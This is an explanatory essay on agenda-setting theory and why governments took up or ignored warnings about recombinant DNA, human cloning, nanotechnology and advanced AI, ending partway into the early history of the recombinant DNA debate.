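# Why some emerging technology risks win institutional attention and others stay ignored

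## What it means for a technology risk to get institutional attention

New technologies draw warnings from scientists, campaigners and sometimes their own inventors, but governments act on only some of them. Genetic engineering, human cloning, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) are useful to compare because none had caused a mass disaster when people first debated its dangers, yet governments responded to them very differently. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, issued safety rules for gene-splicing experiments, less than two years after a group of biologists publicly asked for a pause. Dozens of countries outlawed human cloning before anyone had managed it. The fear that tiny self-copying machines might overrun the planet led to a few expert studies but no rules, although regulators did write rules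 for a less dramatic hazard of nanotechnology, the toxicity of very small particles. Warnings that AI systems might escape human control go back at least to 1960, but the European Union's legal duties for developers of the most capable models took effect only in 2025.

Political scientists have long asked why governments take up some problems and leave others. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) lists the usual guesses: public opinion, the press, and the severity of the problem. Severity is hard to use as an explanation here because each of the four technologies posed an anticipatory problem, one that officials must decide on before the harm has occurred, so nobody could observe how severe it was. Officials had arguments, experiments and analogies to go on, and well-informed people disagreed about all three.

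### Talk, organisation and binding rules

Institutional attention is the time, staff, money or rules that a government, agency or scientific body gives to an issue. Press coverage and public worry are separate, though either may come before or after it. The three levels of attention are talk, organisation and binding rules. Talk covers hearings, speeches and reports. Organisation means that an institution has set up a committee or office, or set aside a budget, so that someone is still responsible for the issue after the talk ends. Binding rules are laws, regulations or funding conditions with penalties for breaking them.

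The policy timeline in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes examples of talk, organisation and binding rules from a single summer. In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a joint statement on AI governance, which is talk. In August the UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI, which is organisation. The same month the EU began to require risk assessments and disclosures from companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which is a binding rule. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July is harder to classify. It reads like a rulebook, but companies may decline to sign it, so it belongs with talk.

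Issues do not climb these levels in a fixed order, and they can fall back. In early 2025 the Trump administration revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had included reporting requirements for advanced AI models. An issue can also stand at different levels in different institutions. In the 1970s, NIH and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, both wrote binding rules on gene splicing, while Congress held hearings and considered bills but passed none.

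Attention to a technology is also not the same as attention to its risks. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is a binding law about AI, but its main purpose is to limit what governments may restrict. It also requires risk management policies from those who run critical infrastructure with AI. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that US federal documents gave AI plenty of attention but its dangers much less. He coded 63 documents, published between 2016 and 2020, that the government had itself selected as its key strategic texts on AI. Nearly 96% of the events they cited were economic, military or technical. Forty documents mentioned at least one such event, while only ten mentioned a protest, a scandal or a disaster. Public warnings from people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared.

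### Public, government and decision agendas

Political scientists use the word agenda for the list of issues that a group of people is taking seriously at a given time. The public agenda holds the issues that ordinary people consider important, and the government agenda holds those that officials are seriously considering. The decision agenda is a shorter list of issues on which action is imminent. John Kingdon separated the government and decision agendas in his 1984 study of policymaking in Washington, which is still the standard starting point. Self-replicating nanomachines reached a mass readership in 2002 through Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, and a year later Congress asked for a study that touched on them, but they never came near the decision agenda. AI regulation was on the decision agenda in mid-2025, when the US Senate had to settle whether a spending bill should bar the states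 from regulating AI for ten years, and struck the clause out.

Attention to an issue can move between the press, the public and the government in more than one direction. Wolfe and her co-authors point out that quantitative policy studies once commonly assumed that press and public attention went together, although research on public opinion had already given reason to doubt this. Howlett and Shivakoti (2015), in *Agenda-Setting Tools*, conclude from the literature that there is as much evidence of governments driving the public's concerns as of the reverse. Influence ran both ways on crime policy in the United States in the 1980s. According to Wolfe and colleagues, rising crime brought press and public attention, which led to more policymaking, which brought more attention, and the cycle continued after the crime rate had stopped rising.

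Whether public attention to AI leads to government attention seems to depend on the subject. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution review (Signé, 2026), describes a study by Schiff that compared attention to AI on social media and in Congress. Public interest in AI in general, and in its economic aspects, tended to come before congressional interest. Public discussion of AI ethics did not show this pattern, even though legislators were increasingly discussing ethics.

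Reaching the decision agenda does not guarantee action. Signé separates agenda setting from adoption and adoption from implementation, and issues drop out at each stage. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act was delayed between adoption and implementation. The governor signed it in May 2024, and after legislators tried and failed to narrow it in 2025, they postponed its key compliance dates to mid-2026.

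### Attention, danger and good policy

The attention an institution gives a risk can have little to do with the risk's size. To check whether its own attention was proportionate, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had about 75 senior managers and staff compare 31 environmental problems in 1986 and 1987 by the cancer, other illness, ecological damage and loss of welfare that each one caused. The agency's Science Advisory Board reviewed the exercise in *Reducing Risk* (1990) and wrote that resources and relative risks showed "little correlation". The agency's priorities instead matched what the public appeared to think was most dangerous.

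This is good evidence, with two limits. The staff had incomplete data and used methods that were new at the time. They also ranked only the risk that remained after existing controls, so a problem with a large budget may have ranked low because the spending had reduced its risk. This weakens the finding somewhat, but it cannot explain why serious remaining risks went without aggressive action.

Foreign disaster relief gives a cleaner test because attention to disasters can vary for reasons unrelated to need. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that American relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. Eisensee and Strömberg argue that relief decisions follow news coverage, which shrinks when other events compete for space.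 Governments can respond more easily to disasters that have already happened than to hypothetical ones, so there is little reason to expect warnings about new technology to get a fairer hearing.

The amount of institutional attention a risk receives does not prove how large the danger is, so a lack of attention is not necessarily neglect. Many chemists thought self-replicating nanomachines were impossible or very remote. If they were right, officials were sensible not to spend time writing rules for these machines. Gene splicing drew strict rules, which NIH loosened within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

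Institutional attention does not guarantee good policy. An institution may take up a risk and write a rule that is too weak, too broad or aimed at the wrong thing. Attention does seem to be a precondition, since officials cannot write rules for a problem they have not noticed. *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, 2006) reports that, in the studies it reviews, a rise in government attention signals that serious policy change has become more likely. It rejects political scientists' earlier view that leaders mostly made a show of attending to issues on which they planned to do nothing.

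### The four technologies

Genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration of an organism's DNA. The debate about its safety began with recombinant DNA, a technique from the early 1970s for joining DNA from different species and copying the result inside bacteria.

Human cloning would produce a person with almost the same genes as someone who already exists. It was a topic for essayists until 1997, when researchers in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell.

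Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). It raised two quite different fears, which are listed separately in the table.

AI refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human intelligence. People worry about many of its effects, including biased decisions and fake images, but the row below covers the risk of catastrophe from the most capable models.

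| Case | Feared harm | First prominent warning | Highest level of attention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | An altered microbe escapes from a laboratory and spreads disease | 1973: letter in *Science* from Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll on behalf of a research conference | Binding rules: NIH guidelines as a condition of funding (1976) | NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978; Congress passed no statute |
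| Human cloning | Injury to cloned children; loss of individuality and dignity | 1971: James Watson's essay in *The Atlantic* | Binding rules: national bans and a European treaty protocol (1998) | Dozens of countries prohibit it; the US Congress debated a ban and passed none |
| Nanotechnology: self-replicating machines | Machines that copy themselves consume the living world ("grey goo") | 1986: Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* | Talk: expert studies, one at the request of Congress (2003) | No office, budget or rule aimed at this danger |
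| Nanotechnology: particle toxicity | Particles small enough to enter cells damage health or the environment | 2002–03: the campaign organisation ETC Group calls for a moratorium | Binding rules: EU notification and labelling for cosmetics (2009) | Research programmes and reporting rules; no general moratorium |
| AI: the most capable models | Loss of human control; use in biological or other attacks | 1960: Norbert Wiener's article in *Science* | Binding rules: EU duties and a California law, SB 53 (2025) | Rules in the EU and California; US federal policy turned toward deregulation in 2025 |

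Dating the warnings requires judgement. For instance, Alan Turing speculated about machines taking control almost a decade before Wiener's article, and biologists had discussed cloning people in the 1960s. The table gives early warnings that reached a wide scientific or general readership.

Speed separates the cases better than the level reached, since four of the five rows end in binding rules. The time from first warning to binding rule was three years for recombinant DNA, about seven for nanoparticles, more than 25 for cloning and 65 for AI. The rules also differ in content. A ban on cloning forbids the act, whereas the California law requires AI developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The two nanotechnology rows are perhaps the most useful pair in the table. The science was the same and governments were considering both fears in the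 same years, so a property of the technology as a whole cannot explain the different outcomes.

### How researchers measure attention

Researchers mostly measure institutional attention by counting what institutions do. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones established this approach in a 1993 book. They tracked nuclear power, pesticides and other topics through more than 22,000 news stories and 6,500 congressional hearings, reading only titles or abstracts. *The Comparative Agendas Project* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman, 2019) describes the shared database that grew out of that work, which covers more than a dozen countries and holds over a million records of government activity for the United States alone.

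Hearing counts are the most common measure of institutional attention. They are consistent over decades, and in the early American data two independent coders agreed on a hearing's broad topic at least 95% of the time. But each hearing gets exactly one topic, according to the Comparative Agendas Project's *Hearings Codebook*, so a hearing on human cloning might be filed under health, science or something else, and a search under the wrong topic will miss it. The most recent two years may also be incomplete. The database doesn't record how speakers framed an issue or which side they took, because its founders could not find a way to code this consistently across every subject, so a hearing where witnesses ask for research money counts the same as one where they predict catastrophe.

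Counting witnesses is a finer measure with the same limitation. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, making it the largest group. That increase may reflect companies' expertise or their lobbying, and the counts don't show which.

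Bill counts are easy to misread. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* (2025), from a firm that tracks state legislatures, reports that American states introduced 1,208 AI bills and enacted 144 in 2025, up from 634 and 99 the year before. Introductions nearly doubled while new laws rose by less than half, so measuring attention by bills introduced would greatly overstate the growth in action. Counts of enacted laws also differ. For 2024, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 131 state laws, compared with MultiState's 99. Much depends on the definition used. The 2026 edition of the AI Index includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and it cautions that one major law can outweigh dozens of narrow ones.

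The number of regulations does not show whether policy is becoming stricter or looser. US agencies issued 58 AI-related regulations in 2025, and the pace had held steady since a jump after 2022, even though federal policy shifted from precaution to deregulation over the same period.

Counts of news stories measure press attention, which is not a good proxy for public or government attention. Comparisons over long periods are also difficult. Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson (2000), in *Studying Policy Dynamics*, warn that keyword searches over several decades give unreliable results, because vocabularies and indexing habits change. This is a particular problem in genetics, where "gene splicing", "recombinant DNA" and "gene editing" name overlapping work in different periods. A search for any one of these terms would show attention rising and then falling, but part of the fall would reflect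 the change in terminology.

Budgets are hard to use as a measure of institutional attention, even though money is harder to fake than concern. Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson spent over two years reading the footnotes to federal budgets to make the spending categories match from year to year. Budget lines also tend to be organized by technology rather than by risk. Stanford HAI puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, but that total combines spending on using AI with spending on making it safe.

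Close reading of documents, like Schiff's, captures the framing that the tallies leave out. He went through some 2,300 pages and coded more than 4,100 paragraphs. But he was the only coder, so nobody could check his judgements against a second reader's. His documents also came mainly from the executive branch and left out congressional hearings, lobbying and private meetings.

All of these methods start from something an institution did, so they can miss gatekeepers, the people or organisations whose refusal keeps an issue off the agenda. A committee chair who decides against a hearing, for example, adds nothing to any dataset. For a risk such as self-replicating machines, most of the decisions that mattered were refusals to take it up, and researchers need interviews, letters and case histories to find those refusals.

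## How issues compete for limited attention

Officials face more problems than they have time to address. A congressional committee can hold only so many hearings in a year, and an agency that assigns ten people to one hazard takes them off another. Governments get around part of this limit by dividing the work. Small communities of agency staff, legislators, lobbyists and researchers handle pesticides, aviation safety or oil shipping at the same time. A president, a cabinet or a full legislature has to take up large questions more or less one at a time. Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that a disaster can move an issue from the specialists to these leaders. Most theories of agenda setting try to explain which issues make that move.

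### Crowded arenas and fading interest

In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described how social problems compete for attention in many "public arenas", including newspapers, legislatures, courts, charities and research communities. Every arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at one time. Maratea repeats some of their examples in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*. A newspaper has limited column space, a committee can hold only so many hearings, and a private foundation has limited money it is free to spend. Problems therefore gain attention partly by displacing others, and a serious problem can lose out because the arena is already full.

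Hilgartner and Bosk named five things that help a problem win attention: dramatic presentation, new angles that keep audiences from tiring of it, backing from powerful political or economic interests, a fit with the routines of the arena where it competes, and a connection to a wider cultural worry. They did not include the size of the harm. Warnings about a new technology are often dramatic and tied to a cultural worry, but new angles are hard to find because a harm that has not happened produces little news.

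More places to publish do not remove the limit on attention. Maratea found that blogs in the mid-2000s could carry any number of claims, but readers had no more time than before. Almost 90% of blogs drew fewer than 100 visits a day, while journalists and politicians read a small elite of blogs.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described five stages that a public problem typically goes through, using the environment as his example. In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and experts may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention. In the second stage, often after a dramatic event, the public becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, their interest gradually declines. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional attention. Downs thought the programmes and offices that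 governments create at the height of concern usually survive the loss of interest.

Later research supports part of Downs's idea. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) examined organisational changes in the US federal government and found that they peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Campaigners who want an office or a budget therefore usually have to get it while the public is still alarmed, or they may end up with nothing more than hearings.

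### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon's study of Washington also explains how an issue reaches the decision agenda, through what political scientists now call the multiple streams framework. He based it on 247 interviews, conducted between 1976 and 1979, with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport. Kingdon noticed that officials seldom start with a problem, list the possible answers and pick the best one, because people cannot consider that many alternatives at once. Instead, he found three streams of activity that run largely independently.

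The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials have come to think they should act on. Many bad conditions never enter it. Officials learn of conditions through indicators (regular measurements such as accident rates), focusing events such as disasters, and feedback on existing programmes.

The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists inside and outside government draft, criticise and combine, often for years. They gradually get their colleagues used to these ideas, a process Kingdon called "softening up". Most ideas fail, and he listed the tests that the others pass. One is technical feasibility, meaning whether the proposal would work and whether officials could administer it. Another is whether it fits the values of the specialists who discuss it. A plan to license every biologist might be workable and still fail because scientists regard it as censorship. Specialists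 also try to anticipate the cost and whether the public and elected politicians will tolerate the idea.

The politics stream consists of the national mood, elections, changes of administration and pressure from organised interests. A new president can make a ten-year-old proposal viable in a week, even if the problem it addresses has not changed.

An issue has its best chance of action when the three streams meet during a policy window, a short period in which officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal is available and politicians are willing to act. Somebody also has to connect the streams. Kingdon called the people or groups who do this policy entrepreneurs. They spend time, reputation or money to attach a problem to a solution they already favour. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026) describes how some entrepreneurs find a worked-out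 answer to a problem that is troubling officials, while others use a political opening, such as a change of government, to promote a favourite policy and then look for a problem to justify it.

The USA Patriot Act shows how much the contents of the policy stream matter, because the attacks of September 11, 2001 prompted Congress to act but much of the law had been drafted earlier. Congress passed it within weeks of the attacks. According to Birkland, many and perhaps most of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. Legislators could not have drawn on the findings of the commission that investigated the attacks, which began work more than a year later.

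Kingdon's theory implies that even if people who warn about a new technology convince officials that the danger is real, the issue will probably stall unless someone proposes a response that a government agency could carry out.

Multiple streams theory is easier to apply than to refute. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 3,459 English-language journal articles that cited it between 2014 and 2022, including 334 whose abstracts described applying it. They also quote an earlier review, which complained that researchers define the same terms differently. An analyst who looks back from a successful law can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics. A harder test is to find cases where all three were present but no policy followed, which studies of successful policies leave out.

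### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose counts of hearings and news stories became the model for measuring attention, wanted to explain why policy on most subjects hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal in a short time. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

Their explanation starts from specialist communities, the small groups of agencies, legislators and companies that run policy areas. Such a group can work undisturbed as long as outsiders accept the area's policy image, the common understanding of what the policy is about and whether it is good. The policy image works as a shared frame, a description of an issue that defines what kind of problem it is, who is responsible and what should be done.

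Baumgartner and Jones's main example is civilian nuclear power in the United States. Through the 1950s and 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress controlled nuclear policy, and most people saw nuclear power as cheap, abundant and safe. By the mid-1970s, it was commonly seen as a risky technology that needed careful regulation. Several congressional committees claimed a role in policy, and Congress had replaced the commission with bodies that included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose job was to regulate nuclear power, not promote it. Baumgartner and Jones judged that by 1974 the industry had effectively lost any prospect of expansion.

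This kind of change speeds itself up. Advocates who lose in one institution take their case to another that may be more sympathetic, a tactic known as venue shopping. Opponents of nuclear power went to the courts, to state regulators and to legislators outside the joint committee. Each new venue gave critics a platform, their criticism further damaged nuclear power's image, and that damage drew in more venues.

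Under this theory, critics of an established industry have to break open the protective community around it. A new technology may have no regulator at all, so its critics have no monopoly to break, but they also have no institution whose job is to listen. The choice of first venue may then matter a great deal, because a research funder, an ethics council and a trade ministry will each see a different problem.

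### Issues that never reach a decision

Theories based on decisions have trouble explaining issues that never come up for a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this point in "Two Faces of Power" (1962), an article aimed at political scientists who measured power by who won open disputes. They argued that people also exercise power when they keep a dispute from opening, by reinforcing the values and procedures that limit public debate to issues they find harmless. In their example, a professor resolves to raise a grievance at a faculty meeting but then stays silent. He may fear that colleagues will call him disloyal, expect no one to support him, or know that a committee would shelve his proposal. Because no vote takes place, a researcher who studies votes sees no exercise of power.

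The political scientist Charli Carpenter found a way to study refusals directly, despite critics' objection that researchers can't observe a decision nobody took. She asked why activists in human rights and the laws of war took up some causes, such as landmines, while passing over others that looked comparable. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she traced the answer to a few gatekeeper organisations at the centre of the network, including Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Smaller groups, donors and governments take an issue more seriously when these organisations adopt it, and an issue they decline rarely gets far, however hard its original promoters work.

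Carpenter's interviews and focus groups showed that staff considered more than an issue's merit. They also asked whether it fitted their existing work, whether another organisation already owned it, and who was bringing it to them. A small group of academics had campaigned against fully autonomous weapons since 2009. After Human Rights Watch took up the cause, governments held an informal meeting of experts on the subject in 2014 under the UN treaty on conventional weapons, and formal talks began in 2017. This order of events fits her account, although one case cannot show that governments would otherwise have done nothing.

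Gatekeeping also qualifies Kingdon's account. An entrepreneur with a sound proposal and good timing may still fail because the organisation that could make the cause respectable has turned it down. The organisation may have refused simply because its work plan was full.

### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on, and even a policymaker's personal experience. One such symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. With a definition this broad, a researcher can find a focusing event behind almost any policy.

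In *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland (1997) narrowed the category to disasters and listed their features. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote his five-clause definition in *During Disaster* and describe it as the standard one among disaster policy researchers.

- The event is "sudden". A plane crash or an earthquake gives no time to prepare, so the people who benefit from existing policy cannot get their defence ready.
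- It is "relatively rare". Car accidents kill far more people than airliner crashes do, but they happen every day and a few at a time, so no single one stands out.
- It is harmful or reveals "the possibility of future harms". A near miss can therefore qualify. For new technologies this is the most important clause, because a frightening demonstration might count even if it hurts nobody.
- Its actual or possible harms fall on "a definable geographical area or community of interest". People can point to who suffered, or who would have.
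- It becomes "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously". Officials have no chance to study the matter, or to play it down, before everyone else hears of it.

Birkland calls an event with these features a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell how much attention it will draw until afterwards. Defining such events by features fixed beforehand lets researchers test whether they change agendas, and often they don't. If researchers called something a focusing event only after it had changed the agenda, the claim that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition.

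### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been trying to pass a general law on oil spills for fourteen years, but the House and Senate had disagreed over whether the law should override stricter state laws. The spill broke the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

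Birkland attributes much of the spill's influence to how it looked. Television viewers saw oil-covered birds and sea mammals in a place they thought of as untouched wilderness, and he doubts that a spill near an industrial port would have had the same effect. He also found that environmental groups testified before Congress more often after the spill and were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil companies testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided linking them to the Exxon Valdez.

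In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant and partly melted. It remains the most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant, but by all accounts it killed no one, and it left no damage that could be photographed. The nuclear industry was much readier to testify about it than the oil companies were about the Exxon Valdez. Its representatives argued that the accident proved the safety design worked because the backup systems had contained it. Regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, but Congress passed nothing comparable to the Oil Pollution Act.

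The Three Mile Island accident probably did not end the growth of American nuclear power, although many people believe it did. Baumgartner and Jones date the collapse of the old policy system to five years earlier. Opinion was also already polarised when the accident happened, so both sides had their interpretations ready and few people were open to persuasion.

The two accidents differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The oil spill did visible damage, a worked-out bill was already available, and the critics faced an industry that preferred not to talk. None of this was true of Three Mile Island. This fits Kingdon's general view that events seldom change an agenda unless they reinforce something people already half believe or happen close together. His transport interviewees mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago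 within a year of each other.

Events do not settle what the problem is. Birkland once assumed that a disaster would make its own causes clear, but he withdrew this assumption in a 2019 paper. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, negligent parents and underfunded schools. Congress mainly passed harsher penalties and funding for school security and violence prevention. It could not easily restrict entertainment, and local governments run most schools. An institution's powers limit how it can respond to a problem, whatever the public thinks the cause is.

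### Slow crises and tired audiences

DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19, which commentators widely called a focusing event, met only part of Birkland's definition of the term. The pandemic was harmful and relatively rare. But it was not sudden for American officials, who had weeks of warning from China, it was not concentrated in one area or community, and officials and the public did not learn of it at the same time. Their evidence for this last point is thinner. Chinese officials reported the first cluster of cases on December 31, 2019, and the *New York Times* covered it less than a week later, on January 6, although heavy coverage did not begin until February and March.

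To measure its effect on attention, they also counted how often six outbreaks or groups of outbreaks, including SARS, Ebola, bird flu and swine flu, came up in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* in each of 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They then estimated how these counts rose with worldwide cases. For each increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, they report almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more stories in the *Times*.

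Those percentages appear too low. They match the statistical model's raw coefficients, 0.706 and 3.394, but this type of model expresses effects as logarithms. Converted, the coefficients mean roughly twice as many entries in Congress and thirty times as many newspaper stories. The estimates also use data from only nine months of the pandemic. Still, COVID-19 clearly took over the agenda without being a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

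Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a package of about $2 trillion. Most provided relief, and DeLeo and colleagues found none that aimed to prevent another pandemic. They wrote early in the crisis, so their finding covers only its first months.

They concluded that focusing events and indicators lie on a continuum. An indicator that rises very fast, as case counts did in early 2020, can affect officials much as a sudden event does. They sort crises by how quickly indicators rise and how long the effects last. A fast and lasting crisis can open several policy windows one after another. A brief outbreak with slowly rising case counts may never reach the agenda.

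A huge crisis may also leave less attention for later events. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compared 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after COVID-19. Public interest, measured by a year of Google search data for each hurricane, was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The paper suggests this is because a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation has made disasters less able to hold attention.

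The explanation for the drop is uncertain. Six storms per period is a small sample, hurricanes differ in strength and in where they land, and many other things changed after 2020. Searches also measure public curiosity, not what legislators do. If the finding holds for other events, a technological accident today might have less effect on governments than theories based on the 1980s suggest.

### Problems with no event

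Rob DeLeo, the lead author of the COVID-19 study, earlier wrote *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015), a book about anticipatory problems that includes nanotechnology as a case. When no disaster has happened to draw attention, someone must point to an indicator that is getting worse and persuade officials that the trend will lead to harm.

Bird flu shows that a threat can win institutional attention even when it has infected few people. The H5N1 strain never infected more than about 120 people in a year and never became a pandemic, but it led American policymakers to revisit how they organised for public health emergencies and who would be liable for harm from vaccines. In the regression by DeLeo and colleagues, an increase of about eight human cases was associated with roughly a third more entries in the *Congressional Record*. Congress can respond strongly to a small number of cases, at least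 when it already knows what an influenza pandemic looks like.

Officials seldom have such a number for a new technology. They can count laboratories, experiments or products, but these figures measure activity, and the technology's supporters can present the same growth as progress. Some slow problems have gained attention only when people connected them to a striking event. Scientists' warnings about global warming drew little public attention until the hot, dry American summer of 1988, which made the forecasts feel real even though one hot summer proves little about the climate.

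Hemesath and Wenzelburger think Kingdon's multiple streams framework needs an extension for these cases. Kingdon assumed that officials have too much information, with many reasonable interpretations and many proposals to choose from. Hemesath and Wenzelburger call this interpretative ambiguity and contrast it with epistemic ambiguity, where officials know too little to say what the problem is or even which data to collect. Their example is a coastal city where the sea level suddenly rises. At first nobody knows what caused the rise, whether it is temporary, or which neighbourhoods are in danger. Once the city has data, people argue about what the data mean and whether to build sea walls or restrict housing.

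When knowledge is that scarce, specialists cannot apply Kingdon's test of technical feasibility, and the policy stream may contain no finished proposal. Hemesath and Wenzelburger argue that officials may still act, contrary to what Kingdon's theory implies, if the uncertainty itself becomes a public concern. Officials will then use an "ad-hoc solution", which is a general rule of thumb or a measure borrowed from another field. The most likely choice is the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful. Hemesath and Wenzelburger cite the European moratorium on genetically modified organisms.

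While there are few facts to check, trust matters more than evidence, and officials and the public rely on the standing of the person who gives the warning, whether a respected scientist or, in Hemesath and Wenzelburger's example, the pope. The two researchers also expect that learning more about the hazard will often increase conflict, because it gives each side facts to argue with.

They say that their argument is mostly theoretical and that others still have to test it. Kingdon's critics already complained that his theory could fit almost any case, and a version in which policy can change without an event, an indicator or a finished proposal will fit even more. Researchers can test this version only if they establish how uncertain a hazard was from sources that predate the policy, such as records of disagreement among experts.

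### What each explanation predicts

Political scientists most often explain why a risk gains attention by pointing to a sudden event, a policy entrepreneur or a frame. All three can contribute to the same case, as they did after the Exxon Valdez spill, so finding one does not rule out the others. But they lead to different expectations about when attention should come and what form it should take.

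To test these explanations fairly and avoid hindsight bias, researchers should identify events by Birkland's features before looking at what governments did. They should look for entrepreneurs who failed, since nearly every successful policy has someone who claims credit for it. They should take frames from documents written before the decision, because officials often adopt a description afterwards to justify it. Even then, one contrary case weakens an explanation but doesn't disprove it, and a gatekeeper's refusal may explain why an event, entrepreneur or frame failed to produce attention.

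| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected form | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden events | Attention jumps within weeks or months of a visible harm or near miss, then fades over a year or two | Hearings and rules about the harm that the event exposed, often using proposals written earlier | Attention rises with no event before it, or an event with all of Birkland's features leaves hearings, budgets and rules unchanged |
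| Entrepreneurs | Attention comes when a committed advocate with a ready proposal gains access to officials, with or without an event | The advocate's preferred solution, in the venue the advocate chose | Similar measures appear at the same time in places where nobody was pushing for them, or capable advocates with workable proposals fail despite an open policy window |
| Framing | Attention changes when the dominant description of the risk changes, even if the evidence about the hazard does not | The remedy matches the description: a safety frame brings technical rules, a moral frame brings bans or ethics commissions, and an economic frame brings funding | Officials act first and the description changes later, or a new description takes hold and neither the amount nor the form of attention changes |

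## Warnings from scientists: recombinant DNA

When NIH issued rules for gene splicing in June 1976, the technique had harmed nobody. The warning about its risks came from biologists who wanted to do the experiments themselves, and it began with a telephone call between two of them in 1971.

### The technique and the fear

Gene splicing depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) isolated one that he called EcoRI. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, found that EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to the ends of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A researcher can therefore join a piece of toad DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own chromosome. Once a bacterium takes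 up the combined ring, its descendants carry the toad DNA too.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which grows quickly in the laboratory and lives in the human gut. Biologists worried that a laboratory strain carrying a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or a gene from a cancer-causing virus, might infect a worker and spread to other people. Escaped bacteria can multiply as they spread, unlike a spilled chemical, which becomes diluted.

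Laboratory habits gave the worry some basis. Fredrickson (1991), who directed NIH during the dispute, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that researchers handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous germs.

### From a telephone call to a public letter

Mertz's own experiment was the first to cause alarm. She had joined the laboratory of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg in December 1970 and planned to put DNA from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Vaccine makers had already accidentally exposed large numbers of people to it by growing polio vaccine in monkey cells that carried the virus.

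In June 1971 Mertz described her plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that she told the class her laboratory was close to genetic engineering. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, was appalled that anyone would put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium from the human gut, and he telephoned Berg on June 28. Pollack had no authority over Berg's laboratory, so he could only try to persuade Berg to stop or to use a virus whose bacterial host does not live in people.

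Berg had authority over the experiment. He saw no real danger at first, but he asked other scientists, including virologists at NIH, and some of them thought researchers should not go past a certain point until they knew more. That autumn he told his co-workers to postpone the step that would put the SV40 hybrid into *E. coli*. Yi gives Mertz a larger part in the decision. She had become uneasy about genetic engineering and told Berg that she would not pursue her original project.

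Berg then asked Pollack to help organise a conference on tumour viruses. About 100 scientists attended it in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They found no evidence that any of the viruses had caused cancer in people. The published proceedings did not mention recombinant DNA.

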